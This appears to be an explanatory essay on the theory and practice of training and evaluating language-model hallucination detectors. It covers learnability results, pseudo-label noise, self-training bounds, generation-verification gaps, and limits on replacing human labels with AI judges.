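For some collections of candidate sets, no detector that sees only examples from the true set K can be guaranteed to eventually stop making mistakes. Suppose the candidates for K are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, and the model outputs every whole number. The model then hallucinates unless K is the set of all whole numbers. An adversary who chooses the examples shows 1 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must in case K is {1}.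 The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then 3, and so on. The finished stream contains every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers and the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

The detector's difficulty is that a missing statement may be false or may just not have appeared yet.

### Labelled false examples remove the obstacle

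In a second version of the game, the adversary goes through every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can then always win. The detector reports a hallucination if the model could output any statement labelled false so far. If K is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the model outputs every whole number, the detector is right once 6 appears with the label "false".

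Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert-labelled errors are essential. Their proof requires correct labels, but it doesn't matter who supplies them. Synthetic hallucinations are also labelled false statements, so the theorem doesn't rule out training on them.

The result of Karbasi and colleagues doesn't guarantee that training without human labels will work, either. It assumes that every label is correct, but about a fifth of MiniCheck's synthetic labels were wrong. It also assumes that every false statement eventually appears in the training data, and the reward rules in Hallucination Self-Play steer the generator away from inventing relations between things the document mentions. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong and how many false examples a detector needs.

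### What the game leaves out

The detector in the game gives one verdict on everything a model could ever say, and a single false statement makes that verdict "hallucinates". Every current language model would be judged to hallucinate by this standard. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a related game in which a generator may keep making errors at a limited rate. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar change for detectors, which would only have to decide whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

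Practical detectors judge one statement at a time. In the game, this task is trivial even without false examples, because a detector can flag every statement that hasn't yet appeared in the stream. Every true statement eventually appears and no false one ever does, so the verdict on any particular statement is eventually right and stays right. But this detector would be useless in practice, because it flags every true statement it hasn't seen. Success "in the limit" is therefore weak evidence that a method would work with a finite training set.

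*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite training sets. For each training problem, a trusted source lists every correct proof, so nobody has to label errors separately. If the right verifier is one of N candidates, the number of problems needed to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, that is about 1,840 problems. Listing every correct answer is realistic for a quiz question with a one-word answer, but a summary has too many faithful versions to list.

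The game also has no source document. A document largely determines which claims count as supported, so a detector that understands the document doesn't need to work out the true set from a stream of examples. The theorem therefore applies much less to detectors of faithfulness hallucinations than to detectors of factuality hallucinations. It would still apply to a learner that had to work out what "supported" means from supported claims alone, but small detectors start from pretrained models that already partly understand this. The training data for MiniCheck and FactCG also includes unsupported claims.

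### Pairs without labels, and streams with errors

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a signal between those in the two versions of the game. The learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which one. Contrast-consistent search, one of the label-free probes that did poorly on paired examples, relies on the same kind of signal.

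Reversing true and false in every pair leaves the stream unchanged, so if the candidates include both a set and its exact opposite, no learner can tell which is the truth. Li and colleagues prove that, with error-free data, identification is strictly harder from such pairs than from true statements alone.

When the data may contain errors, pairs can be more useful than a stream of true statements. Suppose exactly one statement is false. With a single mistake, a stream meant to contain only true statements could include every statement, and a learner could not tell which one is false. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair contains the false statement and corrupted pairs lack it, so a learner can find it despite any finite number of corrupted pairs.

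But if the number of corrupted pairs has no upper limit, an adversary can make any two candidate sets indistinguishable, even if errors accumulate as slowly as log log n, or roughly three in the first billion pairs. This would rule out learning from synthetic data with even 1% wrong labels, but only in the worst case, where an adversary chooses every error to do the most damage. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites older work by Jain that instead limits the share of wrong items in an endless stream.

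### Random and systematic label errors

For real pseudo-labels, the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 responses, of which 800 are clean, 100 contain a wrong date and 100 contain an invented relation. The detector can recognise these three kinds of response but can't memorise individual ones, so it learns the most common label for each kind.

| Labeller's mistakes | Correct labels | What the detector flags | Detector's accuracy |
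| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets a random 20% of each kind wrong | 80% | Wrong dates and invented relations | 100% |
| Labels every invented relation clean | 90% | Wrong dates only | 90% |
| Labels a random 60% of each kind of hallucination clean | 88% | Nothing | 80% |

The least accurate labels produce the best detector. In the first row, 80 of the 100 wrong dates have the right label, so the 20 mistakes are outvoted. In general, if the labeller flips each label with probability e, and a share h of some kind of text is really hallucinated, the share labelled hallucinated is

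e + (1 − 2e)h

When e is below one half, this is above one half exactly when h is, so with enough examples the most common label is still the right one. However, noise multiplies the difference between the two classes by 1 − 2e, so the detector needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

In the second row, the errors depend on the input. The labeller mislabels every invented relation, so the detector learns to accept such relations, and more data from the same labeller only makes it more confident.

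The third row shows that the error rate must be below one half within each class, not just overall. This failure is easier to repair because the detector should score hallucinated text at about 0.4 and clean text near 0, so a lower cutoff would separate them. But choosing that cutoff usually takes some human labels.

Pseudo-labels from language models seem closer to the second row. For instance, ANAH-v2's detector made most of its mistakes consistently. But Wen and colleagues found that random label mistakes did more harm on TruthfulQA than the model's own mistakes. Random errors average out only when there are many similar examples, and TruthfulQA is small.

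### When correct labels can outvote wrong ones

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a model trained on pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the labels. Their theorem relies on "neighbours", which are inputs that differ only by a small change. For a detector, these might be different wordings of the same claim. There are four conditions:

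- Fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong.
- Any small group of examples from one class has neighbours in that class that are together more than three times as common as the group itself. This ratio is the expansion factor.
- Neighbours almost never belong to different classes. The share of examples that break this rule is μ.
- Training rewards the new model both for matching the pseudo-labels and for giving neighbours the same verdict.

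If a labeller wrongly accepts one wording of a false claim, expansion implies that it labelled many of the neighbouring wordings correctly. A model that has to treat all of them alike does best by following the majority. The new model's error rate is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (error rate of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong and μ is 0.1%. If c is 9, the bound is about 2.7%. If c is 5, it is about 5.3%. As c falls toward 3, the bound rises above 10%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

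Systematic errors break the expansion condition. If the labeller accepts every invented relation however it is worded, the neighbours of the mislabelled claims are also mislabelled, so their labels cannot correct the errors.

The separation condition is also hard to meet for hallucinations. Changing 1889 to 1899 alters one character but makes a true claim false. Neighbours would therefore have to be rewordings with the same meaning, and checking that two texts mean the same is close to the detector's own task. Wei and colleagues support their assumption with images, where small changes rarely alter the class. ANAH-v2's voting doesn't meet the last condition either, because it compares repeated readings of one text instead of verdicts on different wordings.

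A companion theorem needs no pseudo-labels. Under similar conditions, a model can sort examples into their true classes just by putting neighbours in the same class. A detector trained this way would separate examples into two groups, but it would take some other information, such as a few human labels, to identify which group was hallucinated.

This theorem also sets a minimum share for the rarer class, which must be more than four times μ when the expansion factor is 1.5. If 1.7% of texts contain errors, as in the NeurIPS peer reviews, μ must be below about 0.4%.

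### Generating and verifying

Self-improvement depends on a model being able to recognize errors that it still makes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this is possible. They turn a language model into a classifier by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and then test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least

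2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

where δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is about 0.3%. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday claims, it will generate wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

Under this bound, a model that rarely generates errors must be a good classifier, but a good classifier can still generate many errors. Neither a generator nor a classifier can infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if it hasn't seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Labelled errors about other people's birthdays wouldn't help a detector check a birthday it hasn't seen, but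 a source document would.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from checking its own work. Their generation-verification gap is the rise in average accuracy when a model keeps only the answers it judges correct. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 54 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 77% (54 of 70), so the gap is 17 points. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training on the filtered answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

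The gap depends heavily on the task. The table gives accuracy and gap, in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen-2.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

In trivia, a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't tell that its guess is wrong. Only the largest models could check a completed sudoku, even though checking one is easy in principle. On mathematics problems, the smallest models tested, including Llama-2-7B, had no positive gap with nearly all checking methods.

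A detector is worse placed in one respect, because checking its verdict is the same task as reaching it. There is no obvious reason it should be better at checking verdicts than at reaching them, except that voting or longer reasoning can improve a verdict somewhat. The errors that self-play and FactCG create on purpose may be a better source of training signal than a detector's judgement of its own verdicts.

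Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and training on a set of school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected rare but correct ones. The shrinking gains in Hallucination Self-Play fit this pattern. The limit applies when no new information enters the cycle, so it doesn't conflict with ANAH-v2, which added new text in each round.

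### A partial reply on facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between models' ability to verify facts and their ability to state them. They taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested the models throughout training. Every model could verify the facts before it could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also retained their ability to verify the original facts better than their ability to state them.

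Commercial models show the same gap on facts they have partly learned. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of errors. Davidson and colleagues mainly had models judge wrong answers that someone else supplied. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which it already finds plausible. A small detector that checks another model's text is closer to the first case, which is the more encouraging one, at least when the two models don't share misconceptions.

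But two of the findings are discouraging for small factuality detectors. After a fact changed, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as true, because nothing in their training text contradicted it. The smaller, distilled versions of commercial models were also worse at verification than the large ones. They lost more of their ability to reject false statements, which a detector needs to catch errors, than of their ability to accept true ones.

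### How many human labels a judge can save

A detector trained without human labels still has to be tested. Using a frontier judge's verdicts as the test labels is cheap but can rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, detector A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and detector B is right on those 80 and 15 more. B is more accurate, at 95% to A's 85%. But A disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and B on 15, so A scores 95% against the judge's labels and B scores 85%.

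A small number of human labels can correct the judge's bias. For example, suppose a detector's accuracy is 82% when measured against the judge's verdicts on 100,000 responses. If people label 1,000 responses, and the detector's accuracy on them is 8 points higher against the human labels than against the judge's verdicts, the corrected estimate is 90%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels this can save. Let r be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks for each answer. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

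1 / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. If the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the model under test is right, r² can't exceed one half, so each label is worth at most two. The judge therefore saves at most half the human labels.

The next table applies the formula to a detector that is right 90% of the time. The last column shows how many human labels it would take without a judge to match 1,000 labels with a judge.

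| Judge's accuracy | Share of the detector's errors that the judge also makes | Equivalent number of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1,640 |
| 90% | 50% | 1,250 |
| 98% | 2% | 5,230 |

The limit takes effect when a small detector becomes as accurate as the judge. Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within one percentage point takes about 3,460 human labels, and a judge no better than the detector can't reduce this below about 1,730. A judge much more accurate than the detector saves many more labels, so the limit doesn't matter much for testing a weak detector.

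A judge that often agrees with the true marks doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a detector is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves a random 90% of its verdicts has no bias and agrees with the true marks 82% of the time. But it saves no labels, because its approvals are unrelated to whether the detector is right. In tests on two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's yes-or-no marks never quite doubled the value of a label, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

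The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the judge's errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a way to do without human labels by comparing several imperfect labellers. In a simple case, three labellers make independent errors and are equally accurate on both classes. A and B agree on 74% of texts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's accuracy p then satisfies

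(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so A is right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The paper's method is more flexible because it lets error rates vary with features of the text, such as its difficulty. It still requires the labellers' remaining errors to be independent. Three copies of the same model would always agree, and this calculation would put their accuracy at 100% however often they were wrong. Different language models also share many mistakes. The paper recommends human labels when independence is doubtful.
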